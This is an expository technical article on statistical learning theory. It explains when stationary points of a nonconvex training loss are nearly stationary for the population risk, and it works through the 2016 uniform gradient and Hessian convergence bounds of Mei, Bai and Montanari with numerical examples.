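# Uniform Convergence of Gradients in Nonconvex Learning: When a Stationary Point of the Training Loss Is Nearly Stationary for the Population Risk

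## Training loss, population risk and their gradients

Uniform convergence of gradients is a topic in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model fitted to a finite sample performs on new data. Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), RMSProp or Adam. These optimisers repeatedly compute or estimate the gradient of the model's error on the training data, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest and the rate of that rise, and then move the parameters roughly the opposite way. For most modern models, researchers can prove only that this process reaches parameter values where the gradient on the training data is small. Whether the gradient on new data is also small there depends on how much the two gradients can differ. They converge uniformly if the largest difference between them, over all parameter values, shrinks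 to zero as the sample grows.

### Definitions and a small example

Let z₁, …, zₙ be n independent samples from an unknown distribution, and let θ be a vector of p parameters. A loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the sample z. The training loss, which statisticians call the empirical risk, is the average over the sample:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

The population risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh sample from the same distribution. We cannot compute it because the distribution is unknown, but the test loss on held-out data estimates it. Differentiating the training loss R̂(θ) and the population risk with respect to the parameters gives the empirical gradient ∇R̂(θ) and the population gradient ∇R(θ), each a vector with p entries. The gradient gap at θ is the norm (length) of their difference, and the uniform gradient gap is the largest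 gradient gap over a set of parameter values.

A one-parameter regression problem illustrates these quantities. Suppose we predict a number y with a constant θ, using the loss (y − θ)². If y has mean μ and the training sample has average ȳ, the empirical gradient is 2(θ − ȳ) and the population gradient is 2(θ − μ), so the gradient gap is 2|ȳ − μ| for every θ. If y has variance 1 and n = 100, ȳ typically differs from μ by about 0.1, so the gap is about 0.2. Training ends at θ = ȳ, where the empirical gradient is zero but the population gradient still has magnitude about 0.2.

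A constant gap is specific to this problem. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, use a more typical example, a classifier for labels y equal to 0 or 1. It applies an S-shaped function σ, which runs from 0 to 1, to a sum of the input's features weighted by θ. The loss is the squared difference between y and the result. Here the gap varies with θ, and the loss is nonconvex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and any point where a differentiable convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. To see how a nonconvex loss differs, take a single sample with label 1 and one feature equal to 1, and let σ be the logistic function. At θ = −4.6 the model's output is about 0.01 and the loss is 0.98, close to the worst possible, but the slope is only about −0.02. An optimiser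 that uses only slopes would have almost no way to distinguish this point from a good one.

The Hessian is the p × p matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along p perpendicular directions. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues there are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. A loss is smooth with constant M if its gradients at any two parameter values differ by at most M times the distance between those values. If the loss is also twice differentiable, every Hessian eigenvalue lies between −M and M. An approximate stationary point is a point where the gradient norm is at most a stated tolerance ε. This is the standard target for gradient-based methods, and *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) adopts it.

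### Why theory promises small gradients and not global minima

Finding even an approximate global minimum can take an infeasible amount of computation. Chewi's *Lectures on Optimization* (2026) gives a classical result for functions on the p-dimensional unit cube whose value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. To come within ε of the minimum, a deterministic algorithm that can only evaluate the function needs at least ⌊L/(2ε)⌋ᵖ evaluations in the worst case. For L = 1 and ε = 0.05 that is 10ᵖ, so twenty parameters already require 10²⁰ evaluations. The function may be flat except for one small dip, which could be in any part of the cube that the algorithm has not yet visited. Access to gradients or random choices does not remove the exponential growth, and according to *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017), neither does smoothness. Even avoiding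 every local minimum of a general nonconvex function is NP-hard, as Jin, Ge and colleagues note in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018). According to Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan's *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (2018), one usually cannot even verify that a given point is a global minimum.

Small gradients are easier to find by comparison. Suppose the training loss is smooth with constant M, and gradient descent takes steps of size h, at most 1/M. Each step then lowers the loss by at least h/2 times the squared gradient norm. The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so the smallest gradient norm over N steps is at most √(2Δ/(Nh)). With Δ = 1, M = 1 and h = 1, twenty thousand steps are enough to reach a gradient norm of 0.01, regardless of the number of parameters,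 provided that Δ and M stay the same.

Reaching an approximate stationary point takes more gradient evaluations when the gradients are noisy. Arjevani and colleagues proved that an algorithm that sees only random gradient estimates with bounded variance needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ of them in the worst case, and that SGD attains this rate. The number again does not depend on p.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science* that, for gradient descent on a smooth loss that is bounded below, the gradients tend to zero and every limit point is stationary. The result does not guarantee that a limit point is a minimum, and it could be a saddle. A gradient that is small but not zero may mark a plateau, as the classifier above shows.

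### From the training gradient to the population gradient

All of these results apply to whatever function the optimiser works on, and in training that function is R̂. To reach R, add and subtract the empirical gradient and apply the triangle inequality:

‖∇R(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂(θ)‖ + ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖

The population gradient norm at any θ is at most the sum of the empirical gradient norm, which is the optimisation error, and the gradient gap. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, call this the standard decomposition. More computation lowers the optimisation error but not, in general, the gradient gap, which depends on the sample and on where the optimiser ends up in parameter space.

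The inequality is tight where the empirical gradient is exactly zero, since the population gradient norm then equals the gap, as in the constant-prediction example. It also gives a rule for stopping training, which is one of the uses Davis and Drusvyatskiy have in mind for such bounds. If the gap is 0.05, reducing the training gradient norm from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the bound on the population gradient norm only from 0.051 to 0.0501.

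### Why a bound at one point does not cover a trained point

When θ is chosen independently of the data, the n per-sample gradients at θ are independent random vectors whose mean is the population gradient, so the gradient gap is easy to control. If v is the variance of a per-sample gradient summed over its p entries, the gap is typically about √(v/n), or 0.001 for v = 1 and a million samples.

Unlike a fixed θ, a trained θ depends on the n training samples, because the optimiser searched for a point where their gradients cancel. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) explains that, for both losses and gradients, the n terms in the average are then no longer independent, so the usual concentration inequalities do not directly apply.

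*Finding a stationary point of a stochastic convex problem* (Areces, Duchi and Sommers, 2026) constructs a problem in which the empirical gradient can be zero at a point where the population gradient is large. The construction uses infinitely many directions in the plane, none of them a limit of the others, and gives each sample an independent fair coin flip for each direction. The loss is zero within distance 1 of the origin. Just beyond that distance, along any one of the directions, it rises with slope 1 if the sample's coin for that direction shows heads and stays at zero if it shows tails, so the population slope there is 0.5. At any such point fixed in advance, about half of the samples show heads and the empirical slope is also close to 0.5, but it can be zero at a point chosen after seeing the data. With twenty samples, a given direction shows tails in all of them with probability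 about one in a million, and since there are infinitely many directions, some direction does. Just beyond distance 1 along that direction, the training loss is at its minimum of zero and the empirical gradient is zero, while the population gradient still has norm 0.5. The same happens at every sample size, and with biased coins the norm of the population gradient can be arbitrarily close to 1, the steepest slope these losses allow.

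The example is extreme because its losses have kinks and because the proposition establishes only that some bad minimiser exists. The origin also minimises the training loss, and it is exactly stationary for the population risk. Still, the example shows that a small gap at each fixed point does not by itself imply a small gap at the trained point.

A bound on the uniform gradient gap fixes the argument. If, with probability 99%, the gap is at most s at every θ in the set simultaneously, then with at least that probability it is at most s at the trained θ, which is in the set. This holds however the optimiser reached that θ and however many times it went through the data.

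The bound is larger when it must hold over a whole set of parameter values. For a finite set of K candidate values, Foster and colleagues note that standard arguments give an expected largest gap of order √(log K / n). For a million candidates the logarithm is about 14, so the bound grows by a factor of less than four. A continuous set can be covered with a fine grid, since for a smooth loss neither gradient changes much between neighbouring grid points. The number of grid points is exponential in the number of parameters p, so the logarithm becomes a multiple of p and the bound is of order √(p/n). The guarantee therefore weakens as p grows, although the optimiser's number of steps did not depend on p. Another approach bounds the gap only where the algorithm stops, using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the output changes when one training sample is replaced.

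### Why close loss values are not enough

Learning theory had uniform bounds on loss values well before 2016, but without further assumptions these do not imply bounds on gradients. Let ε now stand for the largest difference between the training loss and the population risk, and suppose the training loss equals the population risk plus ε sin(θ/ε). The added term never exceeds ε in absolute value, but its slope, cos(θ/ε), reaches 1 however small ε is.

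The effect on an optimiser is large. Let the population risk be θ²/2, whose only stationary point is zero, and let ε = 0.001. The training loss and the population risk would look like a single curve on a plot, but the training loss has roughly three hundred local minima between −1 and 1. Near the ends of that interval, the population gradient at these minima has magnitude close to 1.

The ripple manages this only by bending very sharply: its second derivative reaches 1/ε, here 1,000. Suppose instead that the difference g = R̂ − R has second derivatives of at most M. If g has slope s at some point, then after a step of length h in the uphill direction it has risen by at least sh − Mh²/2. It cannot have risen by more than 2ε, since it stays between −ε and ε. So s is at most 2ε/h + Mh/2, and the best choice, h = 2√(ε/M), gives

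s ≤ 2√(Mε)

A limit on curvature thus turns a bound on the value gap into a bound on the slope gap, but the slope bound shrinks only as the square root of the value gap. Loss values typically concentrate at the rate 1/√n, so a million samples give a value gap of about 0.001. With M = 1, the bound on the slope gap is then 0.063, whereas direct concentration of the gradient at a point gives a gap of order 0.001. Reaching 0.001 through the values would take a value gap of 0.00000025, or about sixteen trillion samples. A better proof would not lower the bound much, because the slower ripple ε sin(θ√(M/ε)) satisfies both limits and its slope reaches √(Mε), half the bound.

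Davis and Drusvyatskiy obtain the same square root for losses with kinks, where a value gap of δ leads to a gap of order √δ between suitably smoothed gradients. Kinks can also create false local minima, however small the value gap. In *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) add to −t² a random multiple of |t| that vanishes as the sample grows, and the sum has a false local minimum at zero with probability one half at every sample size.

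Jin and colleagues designed an algorithm that exploits the closeness in value between the training loss and the population risk. It averages the training loss over random nearby points, which smooths out the ripples. If the population risk is smooth and its Hessian also changes gradually, the algorithm finds an approximate local minimum of the population risk, with gradient tolerance τ, whenever the value gap is at most of order τ^1.5/p. They also proved that no method using a polynomial number of function values can tolerate a gap larger than this by more than logarithmic factors. An ordinary optimiser may stop at any stationary point of the training loss, including one created by ripples, so analysing it requires control of the gradients themselves.

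### What was known before 2016

Classical theory showed that, under mild conditions, the largest difference between training loss and population risk over a bounded set of parameters tends to zero as the sample grows. A short calculation, which Chewi reproduces, then shows that the global minimiser of the training loss has a population risk within twice that difference of the best possible. The calculation relies on no other parameter value having a lower training loss, so it does not cover a point that merely has a small gradient. For nonconvex problems, statisticians had instead worked model by model. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity*, proved that every stationary point of certain penalised training losses lies within statistical precision of the true parameters, which is roughly the error unavoidable with a limited sample. Their models include linear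 regression with noisy inputs, generalised linear models with nonconvex penalties, and graphical models. The proof needs restricted strong convexity, a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in the directions that matter. Other researchers started gradient descent from a carefully computed first guess, for instance in matrix completion and in phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases.

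Mei and colleagues credit these results but note their limits. The guarantees allow many local minima, so a better one might still halve the estimation error, and users have no clear way to know when to stop searching. The proofs assume restricted strong convexity but give no general way to establish it, and the analyses that rely on a good first guess had to be redone for each problem. Researchers in the related field of stochastic programming, where expected costs are optimised from samples, had studied the convergence of subgradients, which replace gradients at kinks. Davis and Drusvyatskiy describe most of that work as asymptotic, and the finite-sample bound they cite depends on the dimension and essentially requires a smooth population objective. In 2016 Mei, Bai and Montanari bounded both the gap between the gradients of the training loss and the population risk and the gap between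 their Hessians, for a broad class of smooth nonconvex losses.

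## 2016: gradients and Hessians converge once samples outnumber parameters

Mei and colleagues' gradient bound holds simultaneously at every θ in a ball of radius r around the origin, and so does their Hessian bound. Both shrink like √(p/n), up to a logarithm, so they become useful once the number of samples n is comfortably larger than the number of parameters p.

### The assumptions and the theorem

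Write Z for a random sample, ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two vectors, and τ for a number that measures how much the derivatives of the loss vary from one sample to the next. Assumption 1 limits the noise in the gradient. For every θ in the ball and every vector λ,

E exp(⟨λ, ∇ℓ(θ; Z) − ∇R(θ)⟩) ≤ exp(τ²‖λ‖²/2)

The difference between the gradient on one sample and the population gradient is a sub-Gaussian vector, meaning that its component in any direction has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

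Assumption 2 places a similar but weaker requirement on the Hessian. For a unit vector u, let D be the difference between the curvature of the loss along u on one sample, ⟨u, ∇²ℓ(θ; Z)u⟩, and its mean. Then E exp(|D|/τ²) must be at most 2. Such a variable is called sub-exponential because the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially, a slower rate than for a normal variable.

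Assumption 3 limits how large the Hessian can be and how fast it can change. The population Hessian must have operator norm (largest absolute eigenvalue) at most H at some point of the ball. For each sample z, let J(z) be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, the largest ratio of the change in the Hessian to the distance moved. The expected value of J(z) must be at most a finite J\*. H and J\* can grow no faster than polynomially with the number of parameters p, with H ≤ τ²pᶜ and J\* ≤ τ³pᶜ for some constant c.

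Theorem 1 then fixes a failure probability δ and sets C = C₀ · max(c, log(rτ/δ), 1), where C₀ is a universal constant. If n ≥ C p log p, the following bound on the uniform gradient gap holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

max over ‖θ‖ ≤ r of ‖∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ τ √(C p log n / n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the Hessians satisfy a similar bound in operator norm:

max over ‖θ‖ ≤ r of ‖∇²R̂(θ) − ∇²R(θ)‖ ≤ τ² √(C p log n / n)

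The powers of τ keep the units consistent. If we express the parameters in units a hundred times smaller, r becomes a hundred times larger and τ a hundred times smaller. The product rτ stays the same, and the gradient bound shrinks by the same factor as the gradients.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

If τ and C are both one, then with 1,000 parameters and a million samples the gradient bound is √(1,000 × 13.8 / 1,000,000), or about 0.12. If an optimiser brings the empirical gradient norm down to 0.01, the population gradient norm at that point is therefore at most about 0.13.

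With a billion parameters, the condition n ≥ p log p requires about 20 billion samples. At that sample size, the bound is about 1.07, slightly more than the noise τ that a single sample's gradient has in one direction. In general, the bound at n = C p log p is τ√(log n / log p), which exceeds τ. A model with a billion parameters would need about two trillion samples to reach 0.12 again.

In general, one cannot improve these figures by more than logarithmic factors. If every entry of the gradient noise has variance τ², the gap between the training and population gradients is already about τ√(p/n) at a single θ fixed in advance, or 0.03 in the smaller example. Mei and colleagues therefore call their condition on n and p optimal apart from logarithms. However, the noise is often much larger in some directions than in others. Foster and colleagues describe the 2016 rates as dimension-dependent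 and, for some models, replace p with bounds on norms.

### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the gradient error at one point θ in one direction, a unit vector u. This error, ⟨u, ∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ)⟩, is an average of n independent sub-Gaussian terms with mean zero, so it exceeds s with probability at most exp(−ns²/(2τ²)). With a million samples, τ = 1 and s = 0.01, the bound is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

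The norm of the gap is the largest such error over all unit vectors, and there are infinitely many of them. A finite set suffices, because one can choose at most 6ᵖ unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/2 of one of them. Suppose the gap has norm G. The unit vector that points along it has a neighbour in the finite set, and the error in the neighbour's direction is at least G − G/2. So if the gap exceeds s, at least one of the 6ᵖ errors exceeds s/2. By the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, this happens with probability at most

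6ᵖ exp(−ns²/(8τ²))

The probability becomes small once ns²/(8τ²) exceeds p log 6, which happens when s is of order τ√(p/n). The factor √p appears even for a single value of θ, because the gradient has p entries, each with an error of up to about τ/√n, and the squared errors add up to about pτ²/n.

The next step covers the ball with a grid. With at most (3r/ε)ᵖ points, one can ensure that every θ in the ball lies within ε of a grid point. If p is 1,000 and ε is a millionth of r, that is about 10⁶⁴⁷⁷ points. The union bound now has to cover all of them, and the failure probability is at most

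(3r/ε)ᵖ · 6ᵖ · exp(−ns²/(8τ²))

As with a finite set of candidates, the number of grid points matters only through its logarithm, which is about 14,900 here. The directions add about 1,800 to this. With a million samples and τ = 1, a failure probability of 1% requires s of about 0.37. The same calculation at one fixed θ gives 0.12, so covering the whole grid makes s about three times as large.

The last step extends the bound to points between the grid points. If θ lies within ε of a grid point, moving between the two changes the empirical gradient and the population gradient by at most ε times the largest Hessian norm in the ball. The assumptions bound that norm only on average. At one point the population Hessian has norm at most H, and a single sample's Hessian there deviates from it by an amount of order τ²p. Moving elsewhere in the ball changes the sample's Hessian by at most 2rJ(z).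 The average of the largest norm is therefore at most of order H + τ²p + rJ\*, and Markov's inequality bounds the norm with high probability.

Because ε appears only inside a logarithm, it can be tiny, say one over a high power of n. The changes between neighbouring points are then much smaller than τ√(p/n), and log(3r/ε) is a multiple of log n, which is where the log n in the theorem comes from. The constant C depends on the exponent c, the radius and the failure probability because all three affect how fine the grid has to be, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the grid size.

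The Hessian part follows the same steps. For a symmetric matrix A, the operator norm is the largest |⟨u, Au⟩| over unit vectors u, so a finite set of directions is again enough. An average of sub-exponential variables has normal-like tails only for deviations up to about τ², and the condition n ≥ C p log p brings the bound down to roughly that range. The proof must now bound how much the Hessian, rather than the gradient, changes between grid points, which requires control of the third derivative. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2018) explain in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses*, the final version in the *Annals of Statistics*, that J\* provides this control and that the sample size depends on H and J\* only logarithmically.

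Later papers routinely reuse this argument. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) applies it to the Hessian and tracks the constants, giving a bound of 4α√(p log(κn)/n), where α is a scale for the size of one sample's Hessian and κ collects the other constants. The bound is in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is at least as large as the operator norm. With 1,000 parameters, a million samples and κ = 1, the bound is about 0.47α. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that the Hessian converges over a bounded ball when n is at least p times a power of log p, and describes the techniques as standard. *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (2023) restates Theorem 1 as a lemma in analyzing the uncertainty of SGD estimates.

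### Which models satisfy the assumptions

The classifier with squared loss (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))² satisfies all three assumptions when its features are sub-Gaussian and σ is a smooth S-shaped function such as the logistic. The gradient on one sample is the feature vector x times −2(y − σ)σ′, which for the logistic function is at most 1/2 in absolute value. Because this factor is bounded, the gradient is also sub-Gaussian. The Hessian is a bounded number times xxᵀ, so its value along u is at most a constant times ⟨u, x⟩². Assumption 2 allows the Hessian a heavier tail because the square of a sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential but usually not sub-Gaussian.

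This classifier also shows why J\* must be allowed to grow with p. The third derivative of the loss is a bounded number times a product of three copies of x, so J(z) grows like ‖x‖³. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, ‖x‖ is about 32 and ‖x‖³ about 32,000. J\* adds only about log 32,000, or 10, to the logarithm of the number of grid points per parameter. If it multiplied the bound instead, the theorem would be nearly useless for this model.

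Robust regression, which fits a line or plane with a loss ρ(y − ⟨θ, x⟩) that limits the influence of outliers, satisfies the assumptions if the first three derivatives of ρ are bounded and the features are sub-Gaussian. The errors in y can have arbitrarily heavy tails, because they affect the gradient only through the bounded function ρ′. In a mixture of Gaussians, where θ contains the unknown cluster centres, the gradient with respect to a centre is the difference between the centre and the data point, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. This gradient is also sub-Gaussian, but τ can grow with r, since the weight varies from sample to sample and multiplies a centre that may lie anywhere in the ball.

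Ordinary least squares with normally distributed features does not satisfy Assumption 1, although it is convex. Its gradient, −2(y − ⟨θ, x⟩)x, is a product of two normal variables in each direction and therefore has sub-exponential tails. The failure is mild because the covering argument used for the Hessian also works for a sub-exponential gradient and gives the same rate once n exceeds p by a logarithmic factor.

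Features with power-law tails are a more serious obstacle. Suppose we know only that the per-sample gradient has a finite variance v, summed over its entries. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability of a gap above s at one point by v/(ns²), which falls like 1/n and not exponentially. With 10⁶⁴⁷⁷ grid points, the union bound would need a sample size of about the same magnitude. Changing the estimator helps at a single point. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) splits the data into batches, averages the gradients in each batch, and takes a geometric median of the batch averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. At a fixed θ the error is at most

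11 √(v log(1.4/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. For a failure probability of one in a million, the factor in front of √(v/n) is about 41, whereas Chebyshev's inequality gives 1,000 for the plain average. But an optimiser that uses this estimate no longer follows the gradient of the training loss, so the result does not describe the stationary points that ordinary training reaches. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) avoids the uniform bound altogether and combines algorithmic stability with truncation of the gradients.

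Networks with ReLU activations, max(0, t), fail Assumption 3 because their gradients jump where an activation switches on, so the Hessian does not exist there. The assumption also excludes the 0–1 loss, which counts misclassified samples. Mei and colleagues argue that a differentiable loss can approximate it well with "little—if any—practical difference". But if the smoothed loss rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width w, its slope reaches about 1/w, and τ can grow almost in proportion to 1/w. For w = 0.01, the gradient bound could be nearly a hundred times larger, and bringing it back down could take nearly ten thousand times as many samples.

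### Large weights and the radius of the ball

The radius r has only a small direct effect on the bound. With τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, raising r from 10 to 10,000 doubles log(rτ/δ) from 6.9 to 13.8, so the bound grows by at most a factor of √2. The indirect effect through τ can be far greater, because the assumptions must hold with the same τ everywhere in the ball. For example, if a chain of ten weights has output θ₁θ₂⋯θ₁₀x and each weight equals 2, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is 2⁹x = 512x. A ball of radius 6.4 is already large enough to contain these weights. Deep networks multiply their layers in a similar way, so τ can grow as a high power of the weights, and τ multiplies the square root in the bound.

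The theorem also does not apply to an optimiser that leaves the ball. For example, logistic regression on linearly separable data has no minimiser, and gradient descent increases the weights without limit. One can cover all radii up to a large value by applying the theorem to balls of radius 1, 2, 4 and so on, and dividing the failure probability δ among them. Twenty doublings reach a radius of about a million, and the division adds only log 21, or about 3, to log(1/δ). However, τ still has to increase with each larger ball.

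*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) handles varying weights by bounding the gap relative to the norm of θ. It studies single-index models, in which the label depends on the input through one weighted sum of its features, and lets ‖θ‖ range from r to R. The gap is at most ε‖θ‖ throughout when n is at least a constant times

(M²/ε²) · [p log(M/ε) + log(log(R/r) + 2)]

Allowing very small weights barely increases the required sample size, since even R/r = 10⁶ adds less than 3 inside the square brackets. Allowing large weights increases it much more. The lemma requires √M to be at least a large multiple of R, so M grows at least like R² and the sample size at least like R⁴. A tenfold increase in the largest allowed norm therefore requires at least ten thousand times as many samples.

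A single τ for the whole ball is also larger than necessary near the solution. In least squares, suppose the features have variance 1 and the errors in y have standard deviation 0.1. The residual y − ⟨θ, x⟩ is about 0.1 at the true parameters and about 10 at distance 10 from them, so the gradient noise is about a hundred times larger at that distance. A uniform bound uses the larger value even at the true parameters.

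Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, remove this waste with a technique called peeling, which divides the set into shells around a reference point, each twice as wide as the one before, and proves a separate bound in each. If the widest shell is a million times wider than the narrowest, about 21 shells suffice, and the union bound over them adds a negligible term of order log log n. The guarantees scale with the gradient norm at the best parameter value, whereas Theorem 1 uses a worst case over the ball. They hold for approximate stationary points and for the iterates of gradient descent, in problems with suitable curvature near the solution.

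### Sparse parameters

When p exceeds n, the gradient gap is large even at a fixed θ. With a million parameters, 10,000 samples and noise of variance 1 in each entry, the norm of the gap is about √(p/n) = 10. But each entry has an error of only about 0.01, and the largest of the million errors is about √(2 log p / n), or 0.05. Theorem 3 in the preprint of Mei and colleagues uses the small size of these individual errors for problems in which the true parameter vector θ₀, where the population gradient is zero, has only s₀ nonzero entries. Such problems arise in signal processing and in genomics, where few of many thousands of genes may affect a trait.

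The theorem does not control the whole gradient. It bounds the component of the gradient gap in the direction from θ₀ to θ, and measures the distance between them with the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. With high probability, for every θ in the ball,

|⟨∇R̂(θ) − ∇R(θ), θ − θ₀⟩| ≤ K √(log(np/δ)/n) · ‖θ − θ₀‖₁

where K depends on the constants in the assumptions. A vector with k nonzero entries has an ℓ₁ norm of at most √k times its ordinary length. If θ differs from θ₀ in k entries, the gap per unit of distance is therefore of order √(k log(np)/n), and k has taken the place of p. To keep training near such points, Mei and colleagues add a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖₁ to the training loss, which favours parameter vectors with few nonzero entries.

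The gradient bound needs two further assumptions. The entries of the per-sample gradient must be bounded, and the loss must satisfy a condition that Mei and colleagues call generalised gradient linearity:

⟨∇ℓ(θ; z), θ − θ₀⟩ = g(⟨θ − θ₀, h₁(z)⟩; h₂(z))

Here h₁(z) is a sub-Gaussian vector computed from the sample, h₂(z) is any other information about the sample, and g changes at a bounded rate in its first argument. The slope of the loss along the line from θ₀ can therefore depend on θ only through one number per sample. The classifier has this form, with h₁(z) = x and h₂(z) = (y, ⟨θ₀, x⟩). A network with several hidden units generally does not, because its slope depends on a separate weighted sum of the features for each unit. The condition lets the proof compare g with a linear function of θ, whose worst case over an ℓ₁ ball depends only on the largest of p averages, which is why log p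 appears.

For Hessians, Theorem 3 considers only parameter vectors and directions with at most s₀ nonzero entries, and the bound is of order τ²√(s₀ log(np)/n). The covering argument needs one extra step, to account for the possible choices of nonzero entries. With 100 nonzero entries out of a million, the logarithm of the number of choices is only about 1,000, and the grid for each choice has 100 dimensions instead of a million.

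With s₀ = 100 and p = 1,000,000, s₀ log p is about 1,400, compared with 14 million for p log p. Once n exceeds a multiple of s₀ log p, the penalised training loss has a single local minimum in the classification and robust regression models that Mei and colleagues study. This requirement can't be improved much, because no method can estimate θ₀ consistently when n is below the order of s₀. An earlier uniqueness proof by the statistician Po-Ling Loh, for penalised linear regression with a different class of penalties, required n to grow like s₀², which is 10,000 in this example.

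## Which stationary points of the training loss carry over

The 2016 bounds apply at any point in the ball where training stops, but what we can conclude from them depends on what else we know about that point and about the population risk. We write s for the uniform gradient gap and γ for the largest operator-norm difference, over the ball, between the Hessians of the training loss and the population risk.

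### Small gradients and curvature

If training stops where the empirical gradient norm is at most ε, the population gradient norm there is at most ε + s. Every approximate stationary point of the training loss therefore lies in the part of the ball where the population gradient is small, which can contain minima, saddles, maxima and plateaus. A better algorithm cannot remove the sampling error entirely. *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately* (Lowy, Ullman and Wright, 2024) cites a lower bound of order 1/√n on the population gradient norm that any algorithm can guarantee from n samples.

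Distinguishing minima from saddles requires the Hessian. Let L be the largest rate at which the population Hessian changes with θ. Jin and colleagues call a point second-order stationary, with tolerance ε, if the gradient norm is below ε and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is above −√(Lε). The square root makes the two tolerances comparable. If the loss curves downward at rate c in some direction, it keeps curving downward for a distance of at least c/L, over which the slope changes by at least c²/(2L). For c = √(Lε), this bound equals ε/2, which is within the gradient tolerance.

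This property carries over by Weyl's inequality. If two symmetric matrices differ by at most γ in operator norm, their sorted eigenvalues differ by at most γ. A second-order stationary point of the training loss therefore has a population Hessian whose smallest eigenvalue is at least −√(Lε) − γ, assuming the same L covers the training loss. In the earlier example with 1,000 parameters and a million samples, the population gradient norm was at most 0.13 for ε = 0.01. The Hessian gap is about 0.12, so with L = 1 the smallest eigenvalue is at least −0.22, which rules out a saddle of the population risk with an eigenvalue of −1. The definition allows eigenvalues as low as −0.36 when the gradient norm is 0.13, so the point is also a second-order stationary point of the population risk, with tolerance 0.13 instead of 0.01.

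A bound on the difference between the gradients does not guarantee that a stationary point is of the same type in the training loss and the population risk. For example, suppose the population risk is −θ²/4 and the training loss is −θ²/4 − cos(1000θ)/1,000,000. Their gradients differ by at most 0.001, but the second derivative at zero is −0.5 for the population risk and 0.5 for the training loss, so the training loss has a local minimum where the population risk has a maximum.

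### Why flat points can appear and vanish

Nothing so far prevents the training loss from having many more stationary points than the population risk, or fewer. Suppose the loss on one sample is θ³ + Zθ, where Z is normal with mean zero. The population risk is θ³, whose only stationary point is zero. The training loss is θ³ + aθ, where a is the average of Z over the sample. The two gradients differ by |a| at every θ, and the Hessians are identical.

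If a is positive, the slope 3θ² + a is never zero and the training loss has no stationary point. If a is negative, the training loss has two stationary points, a maximum at −√(|a|/3) and a minimum at √(|a|/3). Each case has probability one half, however large the sample is. For a = −0.0003, the minimum is at 0.01. The population slope there is 0.0003, which equals the gradient gap, so the first-order guarantee holds even though the population risk has no minimum.

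If the population risk is instead ηθ²/2, the same tilt only moves the minimum from 0 to −a/η. With η = 1 and a = −0.0003, it moves by 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the distance in the cubic example. The difference arises because the quadratic has curvature η at its stationary point. The cubic has zero curvature there, so even the smallest tilt either removes its stationary point or splits it in two, depending on the tilt's sign.

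### The one-to-one correspondence

Mei and colleagues rule out such flat points with an assumption about the population risk. A twice differentiable function is a Morse function if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any stationary point. They call a function (ε, η)-strongly Morse on the ball if it meets two conditions:

- The gradient norm exceeds ε everywhere on the boundary of the ball.
- At every interior point where the gradient norm is at most ε, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least η in absolute value.

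Here ε describes the shape of the function, not an optimiser's stopping tolerance. The index of a stationary point is the number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, which is 0 for a minimum and p for a maximum.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the population risk is (ε, η)-strongly Morse and that

n ≥ 4Cp log n · max(τ²/ε², τ⁴/η²)

with τ and C as in the 2016 gradient bound. This is the sample size at which that bound gives s ≤ ε/2 and γ ≤ η/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stationary points of the training loss then match those of the population risk one to one, and matched points have the same index. Minima correspond to minima, and saddles to saddles with the same number of downward directions. If n is also at least 4Cp log n · L²τ²/η⁴, each matched pair is at most

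(2τ/η) √(Cp log n / n)

apart. Take p = 1,000, ε = 0.25, η = 0.5 and all other constants equal to one. The theorem then needs about 880,000 samples, and with a million samples the distance is at most 0.47, or about 0.015 per parameter if the error is spread evenly. Flatter minima are expensive. Halving η to 0.25 raises the requirement to about 17 million samples, because of the term with η⁴.

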